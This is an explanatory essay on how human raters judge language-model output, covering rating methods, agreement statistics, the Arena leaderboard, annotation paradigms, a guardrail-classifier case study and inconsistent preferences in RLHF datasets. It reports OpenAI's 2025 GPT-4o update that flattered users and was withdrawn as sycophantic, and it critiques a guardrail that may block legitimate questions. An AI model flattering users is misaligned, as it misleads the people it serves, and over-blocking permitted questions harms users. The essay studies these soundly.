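# Human raters in the evaluation of language models: when human judgement is the target and how to include it

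## What do human raters do when a language model is evaluated?

In human evaluation of a language model, people judge the text that the model produces. A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply; ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. A computer can check some things about a reply, such as whether a sum is correct. Checking whether the reply is useful, clear, offensive or funny is much harder to automate, so developers, academics and the operators of public leaderboards ask people to judge those qualities.

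A rater is a person who judges a model's output. An item is what the rater judges, which may be one answer, a pair of answers or a whole conversation. A panel is the group of raters whose ratings an evaluation uses.

Suppose someone asks two models whether a dog can eat grapes. Answer A reads: "No. Grapes can damage a dog's kidneys, and nobody knows a safe amount. If yours has eaten some, call a vet." Answer B reads: "Lucky dog! Grapes are a lovely cool treat on a hot day. Cut them in half first and stop at a small handful." Answer A is correct. Following Answer B could kill the dog, even though it is friendlier and easier to read.

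### Ways of scoring the two answers

A test with an answer key needs no human rater during scoring. The evaluator rewrites the question as multiple choice and a script compares each model's chosen option with the correct one, so the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0. Two well-known tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), work like this. When models answer in their own words, a script alone is not enough. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an "equality checker" among its methods, which is a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the key. People still have to write the key, but the score doesn't reflect tone or the advice to call a vet.

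Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU (2002), for machine translations, and ROUGE (2004), for summaries, score an output by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a reference text. They can give a wrong answer a high score, since a claim that grapes are safe for dogs shares almost every word with a reference stating that grapes are not safe for dogs. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), automated metrics follow human judgement only weakly on open-ended tasks.

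The simplest method is to show a rater one answer and ask for a score, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The evaluator then averages the scores across the panel. Unless the instructions define the difference between a 3 and a 4, each rater has to decide what it is. One rater might give a correct but curt answer a 4 because of its curtness, while another gives it a 5 because the question is about an emergency and a curt answer suits it.

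In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees both answers and says which is better. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that raters often agree more with each other on comparisons than on scores. But the result is only relative. Answer B would deserve to win against a third answer that recommended grapes and chocolate, but it would still be dangerous.

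A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria that the rater checks one at a time. For the grape question, the criteria might be that the answer calls grapes unsafe, mentions the kidneys, tells the owner what to do if the dog has already eaten some, and stays under fifty words. Answer A meets all four and Answer B meets only the last. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two people marked models' answers this way, with a yes or no for each criterion. Whoever writes the rubric therefore does much of the judging. If the rubric leaves out friendliness, Answer B gets no credit for it.

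An AI judge is a language model that rates the output of language models, a method researchers often call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for "large language model"). The evaluator gives it the prompt, one or more answers, and instructions much like those a human rater would get, and it returns a score, a preference or a filled-in rubric. Evaluators use AI judges mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the cost of a thousand judgements at roughly \$10 to \$50 with an AI judge and \$1,000 or more with human raters, and the wait at hours rather than days. These are rough figures gathered from earlier studies, and they don't show whether the cheaper ratings are good enough.

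Raters can also mark errors instead of giving scores. *Human Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides by Reiter from 2024, describes a study in which three people marked every factual error in computer-written basketball reports, and the majority decided what counted as an error. Reiter regards error marking as more objective than ratings, which are the easiest kind of human evaluation to run. Evaluators can also have people use the output for a real job and measure how well the job goes.

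### Who the raters are, and what their ratings decide

Many raters are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Others are contracted staff who do the work for months and follow a company's own guide. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. According to one of the guides, answers should be helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

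Specialised material needs domain experts. In one project that Reiter describes, doctors read machine-written summaries of consultations and sorted the errors into types. One summary, for example, denied a family history of bowel trouble when the patient's father had had colon cancer. A crowdworker could catch that contradiction if both facts were on the page, but would struggle to judge which mistakes matter to the next doctor. Other raters are users who press a thumbs-up button in a chatbot or vote on a public site.

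The best-known such site is Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model ranks the models from these votes. It gives each model a score, chosen so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often voters prefer one to the other. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

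Ranking of this kind has become a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that visitors had submitted more than 10 million votes, that every major lab used the leaderboard, and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached \$100 million in annualised revenue. Labs can enter unreleased models under codenames, and Arena sends them the results privately. Arena, then called LMArena, told its visitors that their preferences had already changed which models get released. The company was describing its own importance, but the claim is easy to believe because labs are willing to pay for the data.

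Human ratings influence release decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests a candidate model on a small share of users before launch and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 it tested an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, this way, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and telling them what they want to hear. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, launched the update, and began withdrawing it within days because it was markedly sycophantic. Nothing suggests that the users misreported what they liked, but the company had treated their approval as a sign that the model was good for them.

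Developers also use ratings in training, where they adjust a model so that it produces more answers of the kind that scored well.

The remaining, less visible use of human raters is to check automatic evaluation methods. Before people rely on a word-overlap metric or an AI judge, they compare its scores with human ratings of the same answers. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the automatic method is meant to spare people the work of rating, but nobody can tell whether it is any good without careful human ratings.

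### Reliability and validity

The quality that an evaluation sets out to measure, such as helpfulness, harm or accuracy, is called its construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that nobody can observe constructs directly. The evaluator has to define the construct explicitly and then build an instrument (the question, the guidelines, the scale and the rule for combining answers) to fit that definition. They complain that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the explicit definition. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

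Reliability is how consistent the ratings are when the measurement is repeated, with the same raters on another day or with different raters. Validity is whether the ratings measure the construct they are said to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. If five people who have never owned a dog are asked which of the two grape answers is more accurate, all five may well choose Answer B, and five more people may do the same the following week. Their ratings would be highly consistent but would not measure accuracy.

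The example is invented, but Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to read, and modern language models write very readable text. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 used impressionistic rating scales like this to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

Evaluators have a standard statistic for reliability, but no single statistic measures validity. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for validity, including whether the instrument covers the important parts of the construct, whether its results match those of an already validated instrument, and whether its results predict something outside the test.

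### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who hardly read the answers can still agree often, if one label is much more common than the other. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The most familiar, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. To get $p_e$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the evaluator multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds up the products. Suppose that two raters each label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

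| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater 1: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 answers, so $p_o$ = 0.90. Each calls 90% of the answers safe and 10% unsafe, so they would agree by chance at a rate of $p_e$ = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the 90% agreement is on safe answers. Of the 15 answers that at least one rater flagged as unsafe, both flagged only 5.

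Real panels can have a similar kappa with very different raw agreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairwise comparisons of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.412. When raters choose between two reports and pick each side about equally often, chance agreement is about one half, so 71.4% is further above chance than it looks beside the 90% in the table. The two people who marked exam answers for *BLUEX v2* agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

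Elangovan and colleagues doubt that the correction is always fair. If a model is good and most answers deserve a 4, careful raters will mostly give 4s without guessing, and a few disagreements over the rare bad answers will lower the coefficient. They advise reporting the plain percentage of agreement as well. That seems right, although in a safety evaluation the rare bad answers are the ones that matter, so the coefficient should fall when raters disagree about them.

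Cohen's kappa fits only designs in which the same two raters label every item. This is rare in crowdwork, where forty people may each rate a handful of answers. Evaluators then use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It also works on ordered scales, where it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Many evaluators report no chance-corrected measure of agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined a hand-picked set of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, and found no such measure in 26 of them.

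The acceptable level of agreement is a matter of convention. On a 1977 scale that researchers still quote, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Caban objects that this scale has no special authority for AI and proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where a score decides deployment. Elangovan and colleagues cite a survey of studies of machine-written text in which the average alpha was 0.62, below even the lower threshold. Some of that shortfall comes from careless rating, but some comes from the subject matter. The experts who compared research reports agreed more about law than about the arts, and better instructions might not have closed the gap.

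How to interpret a disagreement between raters depends on the evaluation's target, meaning what it is meant to find out. Sometimes the target is a fact that holds whatever raters think. Grapes harm dogs even if a whole panel votes for Answer B, so a rating of accuracy is only evidence, and only as good as the rater's knowledge. In other cases the target is human judgement itself, because the quality being measured consists in how people judge. If people find Answer B warmer, there is no further fact about its warmth that they could have missed. A rater who finds it gushing has reported a different reaction, which belongs in the result. Contractors who follow OpenAI's guide have to rate accuracy and warmth together, so a single score may combine evidence about a fact with a direct measurement of human judgement.

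## When is human judgement the thing to be measured?

Some models are useful only if their users agree with what they decide. A filter for toxic comments fails if the people on the site think it removes the wrong ones. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that developers should train and evaluate such models on judgements that represent the users. The two work at Cisco, a networking company, and their argument has four steps:

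1. In some tasks, end users need to agree with the model's decisions. Detecting toxic language is one example, and picking out the main points of a text for a summary is another.
2. Nobody can fully define the concepts in these tasks. Most people understand "toxic" or "a good summary", but guidelines that try to pin the meaning down drift away from how people use the words.
3. Raters therefore have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and reasonable people will sometimes give different answers. There is no single correct label for the evaluator to uncover.
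4. The evaluator should therefore measure the model against the spread of judgements among its users, using a panel that represents them.

Step 1 is too broad. Kraus and Kroll also list image classification among the tasks where users need to agree, but if an app labels a photograph of a mushroom as edible, the users' agreement won't make the mushroom safe. A stricter test is that human judgement is the target only if the right answer would change when all the users changed their minds. The mushroom example fails this test, but judging whether a phrase is an insult passes, because the phrase would stop being an insult if everyone stopped hearing it as one.

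### Three kinds of task

Kraus and Kroll sort tasks using a scheme that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein published in 1999 for content analysis, in which researchers code texts or broadcasts into categories. Manifest content can be observed directly, such as the number of words in a document or the length of a video. Latent pattern content takes some interpretation, but guidelines can define it well. Labelling what a photograph shows is an example, though a few photographs will be ambiguous however good the guidelines are. Latent projective content depends on the rater's background, experience and beliefs, as when someone decides whether a remark is sexist.

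In a manifest task, disagreement is noise that hides an item's true label. If one rater finds the name Susan seven times in a document and another finds it eight times, at least one of them has miscounted, and a recount will settle it. The evaluator should keep disagreement in a latent projective task because it is signal about how people differ. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement in latent pattern tasks as signal too, which seems right, although the information is different. When raters split over whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or a wolf, the evaluator learns that the photograph is unclear but nothing about anyone's values.

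Even the most subjective task has some noise, because people get tired and misread instructions. Kraus and Kroll therefore reject the view that every answer to a subjective question is as valid as every other. They advise running a small pilot and checking whether clearer instructions would remove the disagreements. Hammer and Berland, two education researchers, similarly want authors to discuss in published work what raters disagreed about, as well as how often.

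How much raters agree doesn't show which kind of task they are doing. Kraus and Kroll imagine a classifier that separates factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence praising Indian religions as the most peaceful is evaluative. They expect raters to disagree about "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" The sentence about Indian religions is the most opinionated of the three, yet raters should find it easy to label.

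The accuracy of the two grape answers doesn't fit in this scheme, because the effect of grapes on a dog's kidneys is neither on the surface of the text nor dependent on the rater's beliefs. The scheme was for describing what a text or programme contains, but a model's answer also contains claims about the world. Two vets can read such a claim carefully and still disagree, because the research is thin or because one of them hasn't seen it. Their disagreement is a reason to check the research rather than take a vote among vets.

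### The television-violence study

Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement in a latent projective task by writing ever stricter definitions. They cite Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's account of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers focused on getting their raters to agree and succeeded, but the resulting ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips in which people fall over, in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of martial-arts fights. Kraus and Kroll think few viewers would agree, so the ratings were reliable but did not represent the public's judgement.

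The warning is sound, but UCLA's own account of the study doesn't fit the story well. Both shows did appear on a 1995 list of series that raised "frequent concerns" about violence. The UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997) explains in its third annual report how programmes got onto such lists. Student monitors wrote up every violent scene and took their notes to a weekly meeting, which considered the scenes using 14 questions about context, such as whether the violence served the story and what consequences it had. A programme counted as a problem only if the centre's director, Jeffrey Cole, ruled that it was one. The description of the method includes no agreement coefficient. *Home Videos* had raised concerns because audiences laughed at real people, often children, being hit in the head or groin, with no context given. Its place on the list meant that it handled violence badly, not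 that it was as violent as *Walker*.

Cole told the Los Angeles Times, in *TV Networks' Handling of Violence Praised by Study* (1995), that the centre was doing what a teacher does when grading or a judge does when ruling. The president of ABC's television network group replied in the same article that most Americans can tell the clips are pratfalls. He may well have been right, but neither he nor Kraus and Kroll cite a survey of viewers.

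Cole had earlier given a better example of a consistent rule that gives an absurd result. Speaking to the Los Angeles Times (1994), he criticised studies that only counted violent acts, so that a pinch scored the same as a decapitation. By one such count, he said, the most violent show of the previous year was a retrospective of *Laugh-In*, a sketch comedy. Cole was disparaging rival methods, but raters could agree almost perfectly on such a count and still produce a ranking of no use to parents.

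UCLA's researchers wrote that "I know it when I see it", a Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, was not good enough for identifying problem violence, but Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on that kind of recognition. The two positions suit different purposes. UCLA needed explicit criteria because it had to give the networks and Congress reasons for its verdicts. Someone who wants to know how viewers see a programme should ask viewers and let them use their own idea of violence.

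### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these two purposes descriptive and prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Raters report their own view in a descriptive task and apply someone else's rule in a prescriptive one, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ratings, while a social media company needs prescriptive ones because its moderators have to enforce a single policy. Such policies can be long; Facebook's guidelines for moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

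Kraus and Kroll treat subjectivity as a property of the task, but Röttger and colleagues treat it as a choice for the evaluator, who can use the same posts to find out what people think or what a policy forbids. To show how much this choice matters, they had three groups of 20 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

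| What the raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made the raters far more consistent. Their kappa of 0.78 shows that people can learn to apply this rule, but it doesn't measure how well the rule describes hatefulness. The raters with only a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. People seem to fall back on their own views when the criteria they have to apply aren't spelled out. An evaluator who gives raters a one-line definition may therefore believe they are applying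 a standard when they are reporting their opinions. The stereotype tests that gave crowdworkers only a general definition ran the same risk.

Disagreement between raters in a prescriptive task is a fault to fix, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. In a descriptive task, it may reflect a real difference of opinion or a rater's mistake, and an agreement coefficient cannot distinguish the two. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the coefficient can at best show how subjective a descriptive task is, not how well the raters worked.

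Raters' judgements can still be opinions even when the agreement coefficient is high. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in eight countries where people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Both results describe perceptions of harm, although the second perception is nearly universal.

A prescriptive task still depends on the human judgement of the people who wrote the guidelines. A model that scores well against a company's policy follows that policy, but the policy may be bad. Written guidelines at least let outsiders read the policy and object to it.

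### Hard cases

Many evaluations give one score to an answer that has both a factual part and a judged part. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, collected 34 rating criteria from eight datasets, ranging from whether a mathematical solution is correct to whether a story is surprising. A criterion's name can be misleading. "Logicality", in one dataset of stories, sounds factual, but raters are instructed to measure how far the story obeys "your commonsense".

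The table splits six kinds of output by asking what would change if people changed their minds.

| Output | Would stay the same | Would change |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | Whether each step follows | Whether mathematicians find it illuminating |
| A summary of a meeting | Whether it reports what people said | Whether it picks the points that matter |
| A joke | Whether the model copied it | Whether it is funny |
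| A post with a slur | Whether the word appears | Whether the post is demeaning |
| Medical advice | Whether the dose is safe | Whether the tone is reassuring |
| An answer about abortion law | What the law says | Whether readers find the answer fair |

Once a computer has checked a proof, a panel of mathematicians adds nothing by voting on whether the steps follow. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that is also a question of fact, and a mathematician's reading is evidence about it. Whether a proof is illuminating is only partly a matter of judgement, because a reader may feel enlightened and still be unable to use the idea in another problem. If the evaluator cares about what readers learn, testing them would be more informative than collecting their ratings.

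How good a meeting summary is depends partly on what the reader needs it for. Someone who missed the meeting may want the decisions and the reasons for them, while someone who attended may only want a list of tasks. They can disagree about which summary is better without either being wrong. But a summary that assigns a task to the wrong person contains an error, whoever reads it.

Humour is a clear case of human judgement as the target, because whether a joke is funny depends on how its audience responds. The evaluator still has to decide whose amusement counts. If a joke is written for chess players and depends on the name of an opening, a rater who has never played will not understand it, and that rater's low score is weak evidence of how chess players would react.

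A post that contains a slur raises three questions. The first is whether the word is present, which software can check. The second is whether the post demeans anyone, which depends on who wrote it and how people hear it, since members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves. The third is whether the post breaks a platform's policy. That question is prescriptive, so *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for data that will help build a moderation system. Descriptive ratings are still useful to the platform because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, they help estimate whether users will accept the system's decisions.

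A patient's rating of medical advice is weak evidence on whether a dose is safe. But advice often includes a trade-off, such as whether better pain relief is worth a greater risk of drowsiness, and the answer depends partly on what the patient cares about. A doctor who rates the advice "appropriate" may be combining medical knowledge with a personal view of that trade-off, and the evaluator can separate the two only by asking about each.

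Evaluators are tempted to let raters' impressions of a political answer override its facts. Half of a panel may find a correct crime statistic partisan. Their ratings validly measure how the answer comes across, and a developer might respond by adding context or changing the tone, but changing the statistic would make the answer false. A panel can also show how opinion divides on whether abortion is wrong, but the majority's view isn't correct just because more raters hold it.

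### The guardrail case study

Kraus and Kroll tested their approach on a practical decision. A large American technology company needed a guardrail for a business chatbot feature and had two candidates, both classifiers that stop unsuitable questions before they reach the language model. Kraus and Kroll ran both on 7,795 questions from the PRISM dataset, which they chose because it contains questions that people had rated as controversial or dependent on values.

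| | Model 2: allowed | Model 2: flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1: allowed** | 6,720 | 988 | 7,708 |
| **Model 1: flagged** | 23 | 64 | 87 |
| **Total** | 6,743 | 1,052 | 7,795 |

The classifiers gave the same verdict on 6,784 questions, or 87%. But both allowed most questions, so they would have agreed on about 86% by chance, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.09. The low kappa mostly reflects that Model 2 is stricter, since it flagged twelve times as many questions as Model 1, though Kraus and Kroll take it to show low agreement. With these totals, kappa would have been only about 0.13 even if Model 2 had flagged all 87 questions that Model 1 did. Model 2 flagged 64 of them, so the classifiers may judge controversy fairly similarly and differ mainly in their threshold for flagging a question.

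To choose between the two models, Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the questions that only Model 2 had flagged and showed them to people resembling the chatbot's users. They recruited 86 raters through Prolific, all with a degree and fluent English, and dropped 6 who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 80 rated ten questions, which gave about 16 ratings per question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21, so the raters often disagreed. With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3, most questions averaged around 1.4, and a smaller cluster averaged around 2.6. Kraus and Kroll concluded that users leaned towards caution and that Model 2 was the better choice.

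Kraus and Kroll asked the raters whether each question required a subjective or value-based response, not whether the chatbot should refuse it. "Which of these two subject lines sounds friendlier?" calls for a subjective response, but plenty of office workers would want an answer. The definition of a subjective response also covered any speculative language, so a question about whether a competitor will raise its prices would count. The conclusion follows only if users want the chatbot to stay out of everything subjective, which the study didn't test.

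The company might have decided for itself that its chatbot should avoid matters of opinion. The task was then prescriptive, and the ratings were evidence of whether the flagged questions fitted the company's definition. In that case, an alpha of 0.21 would be a reason to improve the instructions, which consisted of short definitions, an example and a practice question. Röttger and colleagues got a similarly low figure from raters given only a short definition, though with a different coefficient and different material. If the target was users' preferences, the raters should have been asked a more direct question, such as "Should the chatbot answer this?"

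The choice of the 50 questions is easier to defend. The classifiers can differ in accuracy only on the 1,011 questions where they gave different verdicts, and Model 2 alone flagged 988 of those. Even if Model 1 was right about all of the other 23, Model 2 would make fewer mistakes as long as slightly more than half of its 988 extra flags were correct. This assumes that wrongly blocking a question is no worse than wrongly allowing one. It also applies only to PRISM, which is full of controversial questions. Most questions at work are presumably not controversial, and the study doesn't report how many of those Model 2 would block. Kraus and Kroll say they want to avoid a guardrail that stops legitimate questions.

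The paper also averages the ratings for each question, so a question that split the panel evenly between "yes" and "no" gets the same score as one that everybody marked "maybe". This is odd, because the paper argues for preserving disagreement. Soft labels, which keep the whole distribution of ratings, would have distinguished the two cases.

The study supports a narrower claim, that most of the disputed questions seemed to raters like these to call for an opinion or a value judgement. This finding is useful to a company that has already decided to block such questions.

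### Objections

A majority can be morally wrong. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A filter trained on such ratings would remove harmless posts because of their dialect. The ratings could still accurately record how the panel reacted, but it would be a mistake to conclude from "most users judge this toxic" that "the filter should remove it". Kraus and Kroll's argument makes that mistake easy to make, because it is about how developers should train and evaluate models. They acknowledge that they don't try to solve the problem of fairness and representation. A developer can accept the measurement and refuse to act on it, for instance by writing a rule that protects the dialect, though the people who write rules can overlook a minority too. Anyone who thinks that some things are wrong whatever people believe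 will treat moral questions as questions of fact, on which a panel's ratings are only evidence.

People's considered judgements may also differ from their first reactions. The users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have thought less of it after a month of flattery. An evaluator therefore has to decide which judgement to collect. The first reaction is usually what matters for a joke, but for advice about a career or an illness the evaluator probably wants the opinion people would hold after thinking it over. Kraus and Kroll's raters finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, less than a minute per question. UCLA's monitors often spent more than four hours in a meeting, replaying scenes and questioning each other, although the director had the last word. More time doesn't always produce a settled opinion, because some raters have no view until someone asks. The evaluator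 should also choose between quick and considered judgements before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to call the ratings one likes "considered" and dismiss the rest.

Experts and users may judge differently. On a factual question the expert's rating is better evidence, but on a question of judgement the two groups' ratings can be separate targets. A doctor may want a summary of a consultation to lead with the change in medication, while the patient wants to know what to do next, and an average of their scores would describe neither reader. Sometimes the people affected are also the best informed. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to rate harassment directed at women journalists, who know better than most people what it is like to receive such messages. Kraus and Kroll say that their method works best when the developer knows who the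 users are. That is realistic for a chatbot used inside one company, but a general-purpose chatbot has doctors, patients and schoolchildren among its users, and they may not agree on what makes an answer good.

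## When do raters' answers mislead?

An evaluator can learn from disagreement among users only if their ratings express what they think, and some ratings don't. A rater who has to score a chatbot's greeting from 1 to 100 will enter a number even without an opinion, and may enter a very different number next week. Other ratings express a firm but false opinion, as when a rater is sure that Answer B is right that dogs can eat grapes. Asking again will often expose an unsettled opinion, but it won't expose a false one that the rater firmly holds, because the rater will give the same answer every time.

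### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort ratings into four kinds in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings.

| Kind of answer | How it arises | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion and answers because the task requires it | Repeat the item later, and the score changes |
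| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning, and the score changes |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task, misuses the scale or follows a habit such as picking the first answer | Reorder the answers, and the choice changes |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a fairly stable opinion | The score survives all three tests |

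The scheme comes from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. In later experiments, people chose differently when a treatment was described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

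In practice the tests don't separate the four kinds cleanly. An opinion formed on the spot can also change when the item is repeated, because something else stands out the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore had to classify cases by reading them. They found 44 cases in PRISM, the dataset from which Kraus and Kroll took their questions, where one rater had scored an identical answer more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine opinion that hadn't yet become firm.

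One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54 on two occasions. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. In one of the artefacts, the model only repeated the user's words, and the rater scored it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.

The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This doesn't independently support their scheme, because they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Someone who keeps seeing the same greeting might tire of it, and that would be an opinion, even if a trivial one.

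### How common is inconsistency?

The 44 cases came from a wider search for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, they found 240 out of 673 (36%).

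Both percentages include differences that may be reasonable. The rater had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should score them differently. A robustness check with a far larger pool of PRISM pairs gave a rate of 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

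The other three PluriHarms pairs give a cleaner result, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair to mean the same thing. The same rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request worded in different technical terms. The rater may not have understood one of the prompts, but either way the two scores don't reflect a settled view about reactor sabotage.

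Carelessness probably explains some of the inconsistency in raters' answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among raters who pass attention checks. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency between raters, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

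The paper's most striking claim is that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. For this analysis the researchers didn't use repeated or reworded items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of that rater's scores on random prompts}}$$

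A rater with a ratio well below 1 gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the scores vary as much within the theme as in a random selection. The researchers kept the half of the raters with the lower ratios, repeatedly drew five of them for each prompt, and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They then compared these verdicts with those of five raters drawn from the whole panel.

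The ratio is a poor measure of whether someone would give the same answer twice. Suppose Ann scores every prompt about self-harm at about 90 and every prompt about privacy at about 30. Ben scores a plea for help with self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95. Ann has a low ratio and Ben has a high one, although Ben has paid more attention to what each prompt asks. The supposedly consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. They may have firmer views, as the paper suggests, or raters like Ann may treat everything on a dangerous topic as harmful.

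Ghafouri and colleagues report in their appendix that the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. The verdict of a five-person panel therefore depends on who is on it. These flips don't show that the new verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a model trained on their ratings.

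### Is a wavering preference still a preference?

A rater who chooses Answer A over Answer B in 75% of contexts arguably has a real but weak preference for A, and a developer could reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where the rater weighs relevant considerations slightly differently each time. They reject it when the rater has no preference, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant such as wording or order.

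These cases are hard to tell apart in a single person. A rater who chooses at random has a 31% chance of picking A at least three times out of four, so four repeats are too few to distinguish a moderate leaning from none. With twenty repeats, the chance of picking A at least fifteen times falls to 2%, but nobody can judge the same pair afresh twenty times.

Random choices often do little harm to a comparison between two models, A and B. Suppose 40% of a large panel has no opinion and picks at random, while 80% of the others prefer A. A then gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68% of the votes. The random votes shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. However, raters without an opinion can reverse the result if they share a habit. If they all choose the longer answer, and B's answers are longer, A gets only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% and loses.

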